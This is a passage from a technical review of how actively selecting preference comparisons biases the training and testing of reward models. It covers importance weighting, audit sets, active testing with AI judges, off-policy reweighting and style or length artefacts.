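Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, also found that unweighted estimates from actively chosen test images clearly overstated a model's error. Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, argues that removing the bias is the only sensible choice when evaluating a fixed model, since the goal is to find its actual error. The bias can sometimes improve a model during training, so whether to reweight there is a separate question. None of these experiments used reward models. The proof covers any fixed model, including a reward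 model, but does not show how precise the estimates would be.

### When the correction fails

Weighting cannot correct for comparisons that the rule could never select. Suppose a reward model has an accuracy of 84 per cent on the pool, and the rule always ignores the clearest tenth of the comparisons, on which the model is right 95 per cent of the time. Its accuracy on the rest is 82.8 per cent, and the selected labels contain no information about the missing tenth. Using LURE to count correct predictions would give an accuracy of 74.5 per cent on average, as if the model were always wrong on the missing pairs. Using it to count errors would give 84.5 per cent, as if the model were always right on them. The true accuracy must lie between these two values.

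LURE therefore cannot correct the results of a rule that always takes the top-ranked comparisons. *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* recommends adding randomness to the rule before collection begins. A softmax can turn the rule's scores into selection probabilities. Alternatively, an epsilon-greedy rule picks a comparison at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the top-ranked one.

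The epsilon-greedy rule makes the correction possible, but it yields little information for testing. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 picks from a pool of 20,000 with ε = 0.1. About 100 of these will be random picks with weights close to 10, and the other 900 will have weights close to zero, so the effective sample size is only about 100. The developer could get much the same precision by labelling only 100 random comparisons.

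A developer who did not log the selection probabilities can sometimes reconstruct them by rerunning the selection rule from saved models. Otherwise, the developer has to estimate the weights, for example by training a classifier to distinguish selected from unselected comparisons. Estimated weights worked almost as well as exact ones in the regression simulation by Sugiyama and colleagues, but that simulation had only one input variable. Such estimates are much less reliable for text, which has far more dimensions, and they can correct only for features that the classifier uses. Applying LURE to rules that choose a whole batch together takes extra care, because it requires a probability for each pick given the earlier picks.

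Even with exact probabilities, very large weights can make the estimate unreliable. Suppose a kind of comparison makes up 10 per cent of the target distribution but 0.1 per cent of the selected data, so each such comparison gets a weight of 100. A sample of 500 labels has a 61 per cent chance of containing none of them. If it contains one, that single label carries about 18 per cent of the total weight. Most samples give no information about a tenth of the target distribution, while others depend heavily on one or two labels. *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (2018) shows that weighted estimates from small samples can have a skewed distribution and examines how this skew affects the choice of model.

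Kossen and colleagues prevent extreme weights by giving every test case a minimum selection probability. *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (Kouw, 2017) proposes a correction that can be applied after the data is collected. The weights should average 1, so if they average 1.2 in a sample, the weighted error estimate is probably too high. Kouw's method adjusts the estimate according to how strongly the weights and the weighted errors vary together. This reduces the estimate's variance, but it cannot provide information about comparisons missing from the sample.

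LURE assumes that the model does not depend on the labels used to test it. If a developer applies LURE to the training data, it removes the statistical bias but leaves the overfitting bias. These biases usually have opposite signs, because training makes the model look better on the selected cases, while selection makes it look worse by favouring harder cases. Removing only the statistical bias can therefore move the result further from the truth than the unweighted figure. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the two biases were of similar size and partly cancelled out. On the images of clothing, the overfitting bias was much larger.

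Setting aside a random tenth of the labels at the end of collection does not fully solve this problem, because the acquisition rule may already have used those labels to select training comparisons. The developer can prevent this by setting aside a random tenth of the labels as they arrive and hiding them from both the rule and the reward model. These labels still need weights to correct for the selection shift, because the rule chose which comparisons were labeled.

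### Using a random audit set

A developer can avoid weights by testing the frozen reward model on a random audit set, as described in the previous section. This works even if the acquisition rule is deterministic or its selection probabilities are unknown, because the rule does not affect which comparisons enter the audit set.

With 400 labels and an accuracy of 84 per cent, the standard error is √(0.84 × 0.16/400), or 1.8 percentage points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval is about plus or minus 3.6 points. Kish's formula gives plus or minus 3.4 points for the 1,000 selected labels in the earlier example, so the audit set is nearly as precise with 600 fewer labels. The more exact calculation for the selected labels gives plus or minus 2.8 points, but it relies on knowing the correct weights.

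The main drawback is that the developer has to pay for labels that do not help train the model. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many labels. A small audit set also gives imprecise results for subgroups. In the example, 400 random comparisons would include about 80 near-ties, and the interval for model A's 60 per cent accuracy on them would be plus or minus 11 points.

Choosing between similar models takes even more labels. Models A and B differ by 1.2 points on the target distribution. If exactly one of them is right on 15 per cent of comparisons, the developer would need to test both on about 4,000 comparisons for the expected difference to reach 1.96 standard errors. An audit set of 400 could show that the 69 per cent figure for model A is badly wrong, but it could not reliably identify the better model.

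Zhao and Jun used a similar separation in one experiment. They reserved 1,000 prompts that did not appear in the selection pool, generated eight responses to each, and used the trained reward model to choose the best. Two other reward models then scored the chosen responses. The acquisition rule could not affect the choice of test prompts, but the results depend on how well those two models reflect human preferences.

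A random audit set represents only the distribution it came from. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores responses from the current policy, and according to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, accuracy on other responses may then be misleading. Meta collected new comparisons with the latest version of its chat model and held out 1,000 examples from each batch for testing. To measure the reward model's accuracy on the current policy's responses, a developer likewise has to generate new responses to randomly chosen prompts and pay for new labels.

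## How can new test labels be bought without biasing the test?

A developer can actively choose which test comparisons people label and still get an unbiased estimate of a reward model's accuracy, provided that the comparisons are drawn at random with known probabilities. The probabilities can favour comparisons that reveal more about the model's accuracy, and importance weights correct for the uneven selection. If the probabilities are chosen well, the estimate is more precise than one from the same number of comparisons drawn uniformly at random, but poorly chosen probabilities can make it much less precise.

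### Sampling where the model is likely to be wrong

Active testing, as Kossen and colleagues formulated it, picks each test case with a probability proportional to the model's expected loss on it, then weights the results with LURE. Suppose a reward model has losses of 0.2 and 0.8 on the two comparisons in a pool, so its average loss is 0.5. If the rule picks them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, their importance weights are 1/(2 × 0.2), or 2.5, and 1/(2 × 0.8), or 0.625. The weighted loss is 0.5 whichever comparison it picks, so a single label gives the exact average.

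The developer cannot know the losses before buying the labels, so a second model, called the surrogate, predicts them. The surrogate should make different mistakes from the model under test, because that model's own uncertainty is low on the errors it makes confidently. Kossen and colleagues tested an image classifier trained on 250 pictures of clothing. Sampling by the classifier's own uncertainty gave worse estimates than random sampling. The best surrogate they tried was a random forest, a much simpler kind of model.

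Accuracy needs a slightly different rule, because the loss on each comparison is either 0 or 1 and the surrogate can predict only the chance of an error. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) explains that when losses are uncertain, the probability of picking a comparison should be proportional to the root mean square of its possible losses. For accuracy, this is the square root of the chance of an error. Reward model A from the previous section is wrong on 10 per cent of clear pairs and 40 per cent of near-ties, so each near-tie should be twice as likely to be picked as each clear pair. With independent draws, about 880 labels chosen this way give as precise an estimate as 1,000 chosen at random. Making near-ties four times as likely, in proportion to the chance of an error, would save no labels compared with random selection.

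Acquisition rules designed for training can be poor for testing. BALD, for example, gives a score of zero to pairs that every plausible version of the model rates as a tie. But the reward model will disagree with the labeller on half of such pairs, and these errors lower its accuracy as much as any others. A test chosen by BALD would rarely include these pairs, and the few it did include would have very large weights. In an experiment by Kossen and colleagues, selecting test points by BALD's score gave less precise estimates than selecting them by predictive uncertainty, which includes label noise.

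With good surrogates, Kossen and colleagues needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on two simpler image datasets, and about half as many on a harder one. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation enough to use the method on language models. Its surrogate was a language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt, and it was never updated during testing. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well even for testing a model with 70 billion. Across four text-classification tasks and budgets of up to 400 labels, the median reduction in squared estimation error was 32 per cent. With random sampling, squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so this reduction is roughly equivalent to saving a third of the labels.

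The method failed in one case, when the 70-billion-parameter surrogate guided a test on sentences from film reviews. Berrada and colleagues examined the 45 sentences with the highest losses and found that 75 per cent had the wrong label. The surrogate had probably predicted low losses for these sentences, so they had low selection probabilities and large weights. Removing high-loss sentences from the pool solved the problem. A developer could not safely do the same with preference data, where a surprising label may reflect a real difference of opinion.

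Ashouritaklimi and colleagues reduce the variance further with a cheap predictor that labels the whole pool. They replace each loss ℓ with

adjusted loss = ℓ − λ(ℓ′ − R′)

where ℓ′ is the loss according to the predictor's label, R′ is the average of ℓ′ over the pool, and λ controls the size of the adjustment. Suppose an AI judge disagrees with the reward model on 12.8 per cent of the pool, and λ is 1. Whenever the judge and the human labeller choose the same response, the adjusted loss is 0.128, whether the reward model is right or wrong. Only comparisons on which they differ add variation. The adjustment averages zero over the pool, so the LURE estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ.

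In tests with 500 labels on four tabular and two image datasets, this method usually had lower errors than random sampling, ordinary active testing and a method that relied on the surrogate's labels. Random sampling beat ordinary active testing on both image datasets, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly. The paper also derives large-sample confidence intervals, which apply to ordinary LURE (λ = 0) as well. These intervals require a minimum selection probability and, as with other adaptive data, a variance that stabilizes as labels accumulate.

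### Correcting an AI judge with human labels

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use a similar correction but decide separately for each case whether to buy a label. The estimate starts from a cheap prediction for every case and adds a weighted correction where a human label is available:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ [fᵢ + (ξᵢ/πᵢ)(yᵢ − fᵢ)]

For a reward model's accuracy, yᵢ is 1 if the model agrees with the human label on comparison i, and fᵢ is 1 if it agrees with the AI judge. The developer buys the human label with probability πᵢ, and ξᵢ is 1 if they buy it and 0 otherwise. The best πᵢ is proportional to the expected size of the judge's error, measured as a root mean square.

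Suppose a pool has 10,000 comparisons and the judge is confident about 8,000 of them. The judge's choice differs from the human label on 4 per cent of the confident comparisons and 16 per cent of the other 2,000. The square roots of these rates are 0.2 and 0.4, so the developer buys labels for the two groups with probabilities in the same ratio, 10 and 20 per cent. The table shows the expected counts for these invented figures.

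| | Judge confident | Judge unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Reward model agrees with the judge | 7,360 | 1,360 |
| Human labels bought | 800 | 400 |
| Agrees with the judge but not the human | 24 | 48 |
| Agrees with the human but not the judge | 8 | 16 |
| Weight of each human label | 10 | 5 |
| Correction | −160 | −160 |

According to the judge alone, the reward model is right on 8,720 comparisons, or 87.2 per cent. The corrections lower this to 8,400, or 84 per cent, which is the true figure in the example.

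The judge's bias averages out to zero for each comparison separately. If the judge agrees with the reward model but a human would not, f is 1 and y is 0. With a 10 per cent chance of buying the label, the comparison contributes 1 − 10 = −9 a tenth of the time and 1 the rest of the time. The average is 0, the correct value.

A poor judge increases the standard error of the corrected estimate, though. Suppose another judge differs from the human labels on 9 per cent of the confident comparisons and 36 per cent of the others, and its labels alone would put the reward model's accuracy at 92 per cent. The corrected estimate still averages 84 per cent. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for a budget of 1,200 human labels.

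| Method | Good judge | Poor judge |
|---|---|---|
| Random human labels, no judge | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Judge, corrected with random human labels | 0.78 | 1.09 |
| Judge, corrected with actively chosen human labels | 0.74 | 1.03 |

With the good judge, the active method gives the same precision as about 2,440 random labels without a judge. Most of the gain comes from the judge's predictions, since correcting them with randomly chosen human labels already gives the same precision as about 2,230. The poor judge is worse than no judge when the human labels are chosen at random, and barely helps when they are actively chosen.

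Label noise also limits the gain. In the previous section's example, even a judge that always chose the better response would disagree with 9 per cent of individual labels, and 1,200 actively chosen labels would then be worth about 1,940 random ones.

Zrnic and Candès found larger reductions in the number of labels needed in three applications outside reward modelling: an opinion survey, census data and protein structures. For equally narrow confidence intervals, their method needed 70 to 85 per cent fewer labels than random sampling without predictions. Compared with random sampling that used the same predictions, it needed 20 to 25 per cent fewer in the survey and protein studies and over 60 per cent fewer in the census study. The intervals' coverage was close to the target in all three.

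### When the judge's confidence is misleading

Active selection is risky when the judge is confidently wrong. Suppose the judge is wrong about a comparison but seems certain, so the rule gives it a selection probability of 0.2 per cent. If the developer buys that label, the correction has a weight of 500 and moves the estimate for a pool of 10,000 comparisons by 5 percentage points. It is far more likely that the developer does not buy the label and the error remains uncorrected in that run. The estimate is unbiased over many repetitions, but any one estimate may be far off.

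Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) demonstrated the problem in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, using labels and confidence scores from GPT-4o, a language model that is often overconfident. They studied political bias in news articles, politeness in online requests and misinformation in headlines. Sampling in proportion to GPT-4o's stated uncertainty often gave wide confidence intervals.

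A simple remedy is to mix the active probabilities with uniform ones. Zrnic and Candès use half of each by default when labels arrive one at a time. With a budget to label 12 per cent of the pool, this raises the 0.2 per cent probability in the example to 6.1 per cent and lowers the weight from 500 to about 16.

To choose the mixture, Li and colleagues first label a small batch to estimate how the judge's errors vary, then search for the mixture with the lowest estimated variance. Because the error estimates may be wrong, they minimise the worst variance within a plausible range of mistakes. When the first batch is small, this pushes the sampling probabilities towards uniform. In their experiments, the method was essentially never worse than either uniform or ordinary active sampling, and sometimes much better than both. They acknowledge that it depends on choosing a suitable range.

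Another approach is to learn a smooth curve that converts uncertainty scores into labelling probabilities, which limits the influence of any single bad score. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) used this method on chest X-rays to compare the odds of an enlarged heart in patients above and below 40. The effective sample size was nearly three times the number of labels bought, and larger than with uniform or ordinary active sampling.

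Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, question whether uncertainty scores help much. On three real datasets and one simulated one, uniform sampling gave intervals about as narrow as the half-and-half mixture, and often slightly narrower. One of the datasets was the opinion survey that Zrnic and Candès had used. When Zrnic and Candès collected labels one at a time, their active method needed 30 to 35 per cent fewer labels than uniform sampling, but only the active method retrained its predictor as labels arrived. Sfyraki and Wang changed only the mixture, so the earlier saving seems to have come mainly from retraining.

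Their theory supports buying each label with the same probability when the decision can depend on past data but not on the current case. It does not rule out the benefit that a good uncertainty score would provide by using information about the current case.

### How many human labels to buy

The methods so far take the number of human labels as given. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how to divide a budget between a cheap judge and expensive human labels. If every comparison has the same chance of getting a human label, the best probability is

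p = √[(judge cost / human cost) × M/(V − M)]

V is the variance of the human result, and M is the mean squared difference between the human and judge results. When each result is either 0 or 1, M is the share of comparisons on which the judge and the human differ.

In the example, V is 0.84 × 0.16, or 0.134, and M is 0.064 for the good judge. If a human label costs 100 times as much as a judgment from the AI, p is 9.5 per cent. For the same precision, the developer would then pay about 42 per cent less than with human labels alone, as long as there are enough comparisons for the judge to label. For the poor judge, M is 0.144, which is larger than V, so under the formula the developer should buy only human labels.

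Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive an active version, in which the probability of buying a human label rises with the judge's expected error and reaches one above a certain threshold. This helps when the judge is much less reliable on some comparisons than on others. Both versions depend on quantities that the developer must first estimate by spending some of the budget on a pilot batch.

### When the judge also supplies the training labels

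The three selection studies described at the start all used machine-generated labels for training. A reward model trained this way can learn the judge's errors, and a test that relies on the same judge will count those errors as correct. A reward model that copied the poor judge perfectly would score 100 per cent on that judge's labels but agree with only 85.6 per cent of the human labels. Correcting the judge's score with randomly drawn human labels would give 85.6 per cent on average, even though the reward model and the judge share every mistake.

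The same correction can be applied to the training labels. Zrnic and Candès replace the results in their estimator with losses. Each case contributes the loss on its predicted label and, if a human label is available, a weighted difference between the losses on the human and predicted labels. Their theory covers convex losses, such as logistic regression on fixed features, so it could apply to the last layer of a reward model but not to a whole neural network. Du and colleagues instead model the judge's bias. The weighted correction doesn't need such a model, but it requires every comparison to have some chance of getting a human label.

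### Choosing the probabilities and keeping records

It is sensible to start by correcting the judge with randomly chosen human labels, because this gives most of the benefit in the example and bad uncertainty scores cannot affect it. A pilot batch can then show whether active selection is worth adding. For instance, if the judge were wrong on 1 per cent of the items in nine-tenths of the pool and 40 per cent of those in the remaining tenth, the best active selection probabilities would cut the variance of the correction by more than half compared with random selection.

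If the developer selects actively, mixing in uniform sampling keeps every item's selection probability above a minimum. If half the sampling is uniform, no label can have more than twice its weight under uniform sampling, and the variance of the correction can only roughly double, however bad the uncertainty scores are. A larger uniform share gives more protection against bad scores but reduces the possible gain from active selection.

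Labels chosen where the judge is likely to disagree with people can also be used to test several reward models, because that disagreement does not depend on which reward model is being tested. If labels are instead chosen where one reward model is likely to be wrong, they may be inefficient for testing another, though the weighted estimate remains unbiased.

The developer cannot always reconstruct the probabilities later, so the records should include:

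- the full list of comparisons in the pool, including those nobody labelled
- the judge's version, prompt and answer for each comparison, saved before the human label arrives
- the final selection probabilities, after any mixing, rounding or adjustment to meet the budget
- the result of each random draw and, for LURE, the order of the picks and the number of comparisons left in the pool
- the version of each reward model tested
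- every human label, including repeated labels and skipped comparisons

The estimate assumes that every selected comparison gets a label. If labellers skip difficult pairs, the real chance of getting a label for those pairs is lower than the recorded probability, and the weights no longer remove the bias. Sending skipped pairs to another labeller can reduce the problem. As with a random audit set, the developer should also set the budget in advance or use a confidence sequence.

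## Should reward model training be reweighted?

A developer can use importance weights in training as well as in testing by multiplying each comparison's loss by its weight. This can correct a reward model that selection has pushed towards the wrong compromise between conflicting preferences. But weights add noise, and in experiments with small neural networks they either did not help or made the results slightly worse. No one seems to have published a test of this correction on a reward model trained with actively selected comparisons.

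### When selection changes what the model learns

Suppose a reward model scores responses only by length. In every pair, the longer response scores w more than the shorter one, where w is learned in training. Labellers prefer the longer response 70 per cent of the time on everyday questions and 40 per cent on coding prompts, and the target distribution contains equal numbers of each. No single value of w fits both rates, so training gives the value that reproduces the overall rate.

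| Training data | Labellers prefer the longer response | Fitted w |
|---|---|---|
| Random: 50% coding | 55% | 0.20 |
| Selected: 80% coding | 46% | −0.16 |
| Selected, with importance weights | 55% | 0.20 |

The model trained on random comparisons rewards long responses on all prompts, while the one trained on selected comparisons rewards short ones. Collecting more labels with the same selection rule would only bring w closer to −0.16. Weighting coding comparisons by 0.625 and everyday questions by 2.5 restores the right value of w, but by Kish's formula, 1,000 labels then give only about as much precision as 640 equally weighted ones.

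*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves a general version of this result. Apart from constants, the expected Bradley–Terry loss is the average, over the pairs in the data, of

p ln(p/p̂) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − p̂)]

where p is the true probability that labellers prefer the first response and p̂ is the model's prediction. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two agree. If the model can match p on every pair, the best fit is the same however often each pair appears. If it can't, it fits the common pairs better at the expense of the rare ones, so the acquisition rule helps decide which reward function the model learns.

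A model with a separate length weight for each kind of prompt could match both rates. Its weights would approach 0.85 for everyday questions and −0.41 for coding under either mix, so selection would affect only their precision. With 1,000 labels, switching from the random mix to the selected one would raise the standard error of the everyday weight from 0.10 to 0.15 and lower the standard error of the coding weight from 0.09 to 0.07.

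Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) illustrate the same contrast in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, using data from the curve y = x². When they sampled only part of the range, a model of the form βx² still predicted well everywhere, but a straight line predicted much worse than it did with representative data. In their simulations of linear models, the bias grew as the model became more wrong and shrank when the model assumed noisier observations. The selection rule in these simulations did not use the outcomes, so the bias came from selection shift, not adaptivity. The same patterns appeared in a simulated preference-learning experiment.

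Another option is to change the acquisition rule. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, divide a model's squared error into the error of the best compromise the model can make, the distance between the fitted model and that compromise, and a term for how the two interact. In the length example, the best compromise predicts 55 per cent for both kinds of prompt and has a mean squared error of 0.0225. Selection moves the prediction to 46 per cent, which adds 0.0081. The interaction is zero in this example, but in other models it can increase the error or partly offset it. Tang and colleagues designed a rule that selects comparisons for information, representativeness and a favourable interaction. In their experiments, it outperformed rules that selected only for information or representativeness.

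### Why a larger model may not be enough

A large neural network could easily learn that length matters differently for code. But a reward model of any size gives each response a single score, and single scores cannot represent some patterns of preference.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user, each following the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

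| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score for type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| True score for type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Shirali and colleagues studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model but implicitly fits Bradley–Terry scores. With unlimited data, DPO ranks responses by their average chance of beating an alternative drawn from the data. In one example, responses 1 and 2 are almost tied against each other, but response 1 beats response 3 in 57 per cent of comparisons and response 2 beats it in only 52 per cent. Adding more of response 3 to the data therefore raises response 1 relative to response 2. When the first two responses are equally common, raising the third's share from 2 to 4 per cent is enough to change the top-ranked response from 2 to 1.

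Shirali and colleagues also found the effect in a survey of 5,101 people about buying an electric vehicle. They estimated scores for different political groups, and changing the distribution of alternatives by a fifth changed which answer ranked first. Similar reasoning applies to RLHF, but the ranking result assumes that the alternatives are drawn independently. An acquisition rule chooses both responses together, so its effect could be larger or smaller.

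*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that a restricted model can even rank the best response last. In its example, responses A, B and C have true scores of 1, 2 and 0, but the model can only give them scores of θ, −θ and 0. When all three pairs are compared equally often, the best fit is θ = −0.43, which correctly ranks B first. If more than about 65 per cent of the comparisons are between A and C, A's wins make θ positive, which ranks B last. Gopalan and colleagues also prove that the resulting policy can be worse on average than the one it started from, even with unlimited data. Real language models have far more parameters, so the example does not show how often this happens in practice.

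### Why correction can fail to help neural networks

*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, which introduced the LURE weights described earlier for testing, also used them to weight the training loss. In linear regression, weighting lowered the error on the whole population and gave nearly the best possible model from only a few labels. In a Bayesian neural network with about 80,000 parameters, trained on a deliberately unbalanced and noisy set of handwritten digits, weighting slightly worsened the test loss and worsened accuracy a little more. Results were similar or slightly worse with images of clothing, a balanced set of digits and another kind of Bayesian network.

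Part of the explanation is how far each data point's influence extends. In linear regression, a few unusual points can tilt the whole line, so having too many of them changes predictions everywhere. A flexible network can fit unusual points without changing its predictions much elsewhere.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth also argue that active learning bias, which comes from selecting difficult cases, partly cancels the opposite bias from overfitting described earlier. Suppose a network's true average loss is 0.50, difficult cases add 0.10 to the training loss, and overfitting subtracts 0.12. The unweighted training loss is 0.48, close to the true loss. Weighting removes the 0.10 and leaves 0.38, so training minimises a less accurate estimate of the true loss. On this account, selecting difficult cases regularises the network, which discourages overfitting. If overfitting were negligible, as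 in their linear regression, removing the active learning bias would help.

In *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation with a type of network designed to overfit less by favouring simple functions at first and allowing more complex ones as data accumulate. The network overfitted less than a standard alternative, and the weights removed the bias from estimates of its loss. Weighted training still made almost no difference to the test loss across nine small regression datasets, though it should have helped if cancellation were the main obstacle.

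Murray and colleagues instead blame the extra variance from the weights. They point out that expected test error is the sum of squared bias and variance, so the two cannot cancel. Overfitting contributes to the variance, and importance weights can increase variance by more than they reduce squared bias. Their experiment does not settle the question, partly because their selection rule did not concentrate on certain points to the same degree as the rule used for the earlier linear regression.

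Both explanations suggest that weighting is more likely to help when data is plentiful and the weights are moderate, but neither study shows whether this holds for a reward model with billions of parameters. Training only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model is closer to the linear regression case than retraining the whole network. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth also expect the correction to matter less when the pool differs from the cases of interest, because that mismatch tends to cause larger errors. Reinforcement learning creates such a mismatch, since the policy moves away from the one that wrote the training responses.

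### Weighting towards the current policy

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* addresses that mismatch. Its method, OCRM, reuses the original labels as the policy changes:

1. Train a reward model on pairs of responses from the starting policy.
2. Train the policy against it on 100,000 generated responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy.
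3. Weight every original comparison by how much more or less likely the current policy is to produce its two responses.
4. Retrain the reward model with these weights.
5. Continue training the policy against the new reward model, now with a penalty for moving too far from the current policy, and repeat.

If the current policy is twice as likely as the starting policy to write one response and three times as likely to write the other, the comparison's full weight is 2 × 3 = 6. The paper proves that with these weights, the reward model approaches the best available fit for the current policy's responses as the amount of data grows. The guarantee weakens as the largest possible weight increases.

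Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, who developed the method, tested it on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot requests. They used a larger reward model instead of human labellers to label the training pairs and judge the final responses. The table shows how often this larger model rated each policy's response above a reference response.

| Method | Pythia 1B, summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | Pythia 6.9B, summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat |
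|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 17.8% | 31.6% | 27.5% | 39.3% |
| DPO | 43.7% | 76.1% | 70.3% | 67.6% |
| WPO | 47.0% | 77.1% | 71.5% | 64.5% |
| RLP-SPG | 57.1% | 72.8% | not tested | 60.8% |
| Standard RLHF | 62.9% | 80.5% | 64.9% | 66.1% |
| OCRM, three rounds | 73.6% | 89.6% | 79.8% | 69.5% |

WPO is a version of DPO that weights comparisons by the current policy's probabilities but does not divide by the starting policy's. RLP-SPG retrains the reward model on new responses with machine-generated labels. OCRM had the highest win rate in all four settings. For the smallest model, it took about 19 per cent longer than standard RLHF. OCRM still led when GPT-4.1 nano provided the training labels and judged the results, with a win rate of 70.4 per cent compared with 57.0 per cent.

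However, the experiments provide little evidence that the weights themselves caused the improvement, because most comparisons counted almost equally. Unmodified weights would be extremely uneven, since a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. The experiments therefore capped the ratio at 10 and raised the result to the power 0.001. No weight can then exceed about 1.002, and a pair that the current policy is a million times less likely to produce still has a weight of 0.986.

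The ablations, which test parts of the method separately, support the same conclusion. In a single run, standard RLHF had a win rate of 59.6 per cent. Changing only the reference policy for the penalty raised this to 67.5 per cent, compared with 68.6 per cent for two rounds of the full method and 71.7 per cent for three. None of the reported ablations retrained the reward model with equal weights, so the remaining gain could come from retraining alone. Stronger weights did not clearly help either. Without the cap, win rates were 74.3, 70.0, 74.3 and 72.2 per cent as the exponent rose from 0.001 to 0.03.

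### Choosing a target for the weights

The OCRM results are compatible with the earlier experiments with neural networks, because the two corrections have different targets. LURE weights make the selected cases represent the original pool, while OCRM weights make the starting policy's responses represent those of the current policy. The OCRM experiments used randomly sampled pairs, with no acquisition rule.

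A developer who selects comparisons actively and then trains a policy may need to correct for both the selection and the change in policy. If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to produce a pair, but the acquisition rule was six times as likely as random selection to pick it, the combined weight would be 3/6, or 0.5. This follows from the standard theory of importance weighting, but no one seems to have tested it on reward models. The correction requires the selection probabilities and the probability of each response under the policy that generated it. In a system like that of Melikidze and colleagues, the response probabilities would have to come from 30 language models.

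Partial weights correct some of the bias and add less noise than full weights. In the length example, taking the square root of each weight changes w from −0.16 to 0, a little under half of the full correction, and gives an effective sample size of 900, compared with 640 under full weights. A developer could train reward models with no weights, partial weights and full weights, then choose between them using randomly drawn comparisons outside the audit set.

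*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses unlabelled target data instead of weights. While the reward model learns from labelled comparisons, a second network is trained to distinguish the text of these comparisons from the target text, and the reward model's underlying language model learns internal features that make this difficult. The method raised average accuracy over training on the labelled data alone, from 62.1 to 66.1 per cent when transferring preferences from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, and from 67.1 to 70.3 per cent when transferring them from polished text to informal internet posts.

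Active selection leaves a large unlabelled pool that could serve as the target data, and this method needs no selection probabilities. But it could do harm if the features that distinguish the labelled data from the pool also affect preferences. For example, a model that could no longer tell coding prompts from everyday questions would have to give length the same weight in both.

### Style and length artefacts

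Reward models can also learn to reward superficial features that happen to be common among preferred responses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models and three language-model judges on pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs. The reward models disagreed with the majority on more than 50 per cent of pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15 per cent for list formatting, which people often liked too.

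Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the preference dataset used to train all four reward models. When only one response used list formatting, labellers preferred that response 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one used jargon, they preferred it 54.4 per cent of the time. In the test pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. This suggests that the models exaggerated patterns in their training data, although correlations alone cannot prove where the bias came from.

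An acquisition rule could strengthen such patterns by changing which responses win and lose. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* shows that if winners and losers are drawn independently for each prompt, a response's Bradley–Terry score is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. Suppose a rule often pairs a strong language model with a weak one, and the strong one uses more bullet points. If 60 per cent of winners and 30 per cent of losers have bullet points, a reward model that uses only this feature will give a bulleted response a 78 per cent chance of beating one without bullets. If random comparisons would instead give figures of 45 and 40 per cent, the chance would be 55 per cent.

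Importance weights could at best reduce the 78 per cent to 55, because they cannot remove a pattern that is also present in the target distribution. To remove such a pattern, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature was marked as worse. This reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, with little change in performance on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models.

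No study seems to have traced a style or length bias in a reward model to a particular acquisition rule. Melikidze and colleagues warn that their selection system may amplify biases in prompts, annotators or judges, but they present this as a general risk, not a finding. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) warns that a reward model's preference for long responses would distort any selection based on its scores. Its method therefore balances the lengths of training examples and adds a length penalty when training the reward models that guide selection.

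*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) comes closest to a direct test. It compares reward models trained on a tenth of a preference dataset, using either pairs chosen by a difficulty rule or the longest pairs. The longest pairs gave better benchmark results than random ones but clearly worse than the difficulty rule, so length alone does not explain that rule's advantage. The comparison does not show whether the resulting reward model favours long responses more than one trained on random pairs.

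To find out, a developer could train one reward model on actively selected comparisons and another on the same number of randomly chosen ones from the same pool. Testing both on pairs that differ only in length or style, like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, would show how much of the bias comes from selection. Retraining the first model with weights and repeating the test would show how much of the bias the weights remove.

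## What can benchmarks say about active selection?

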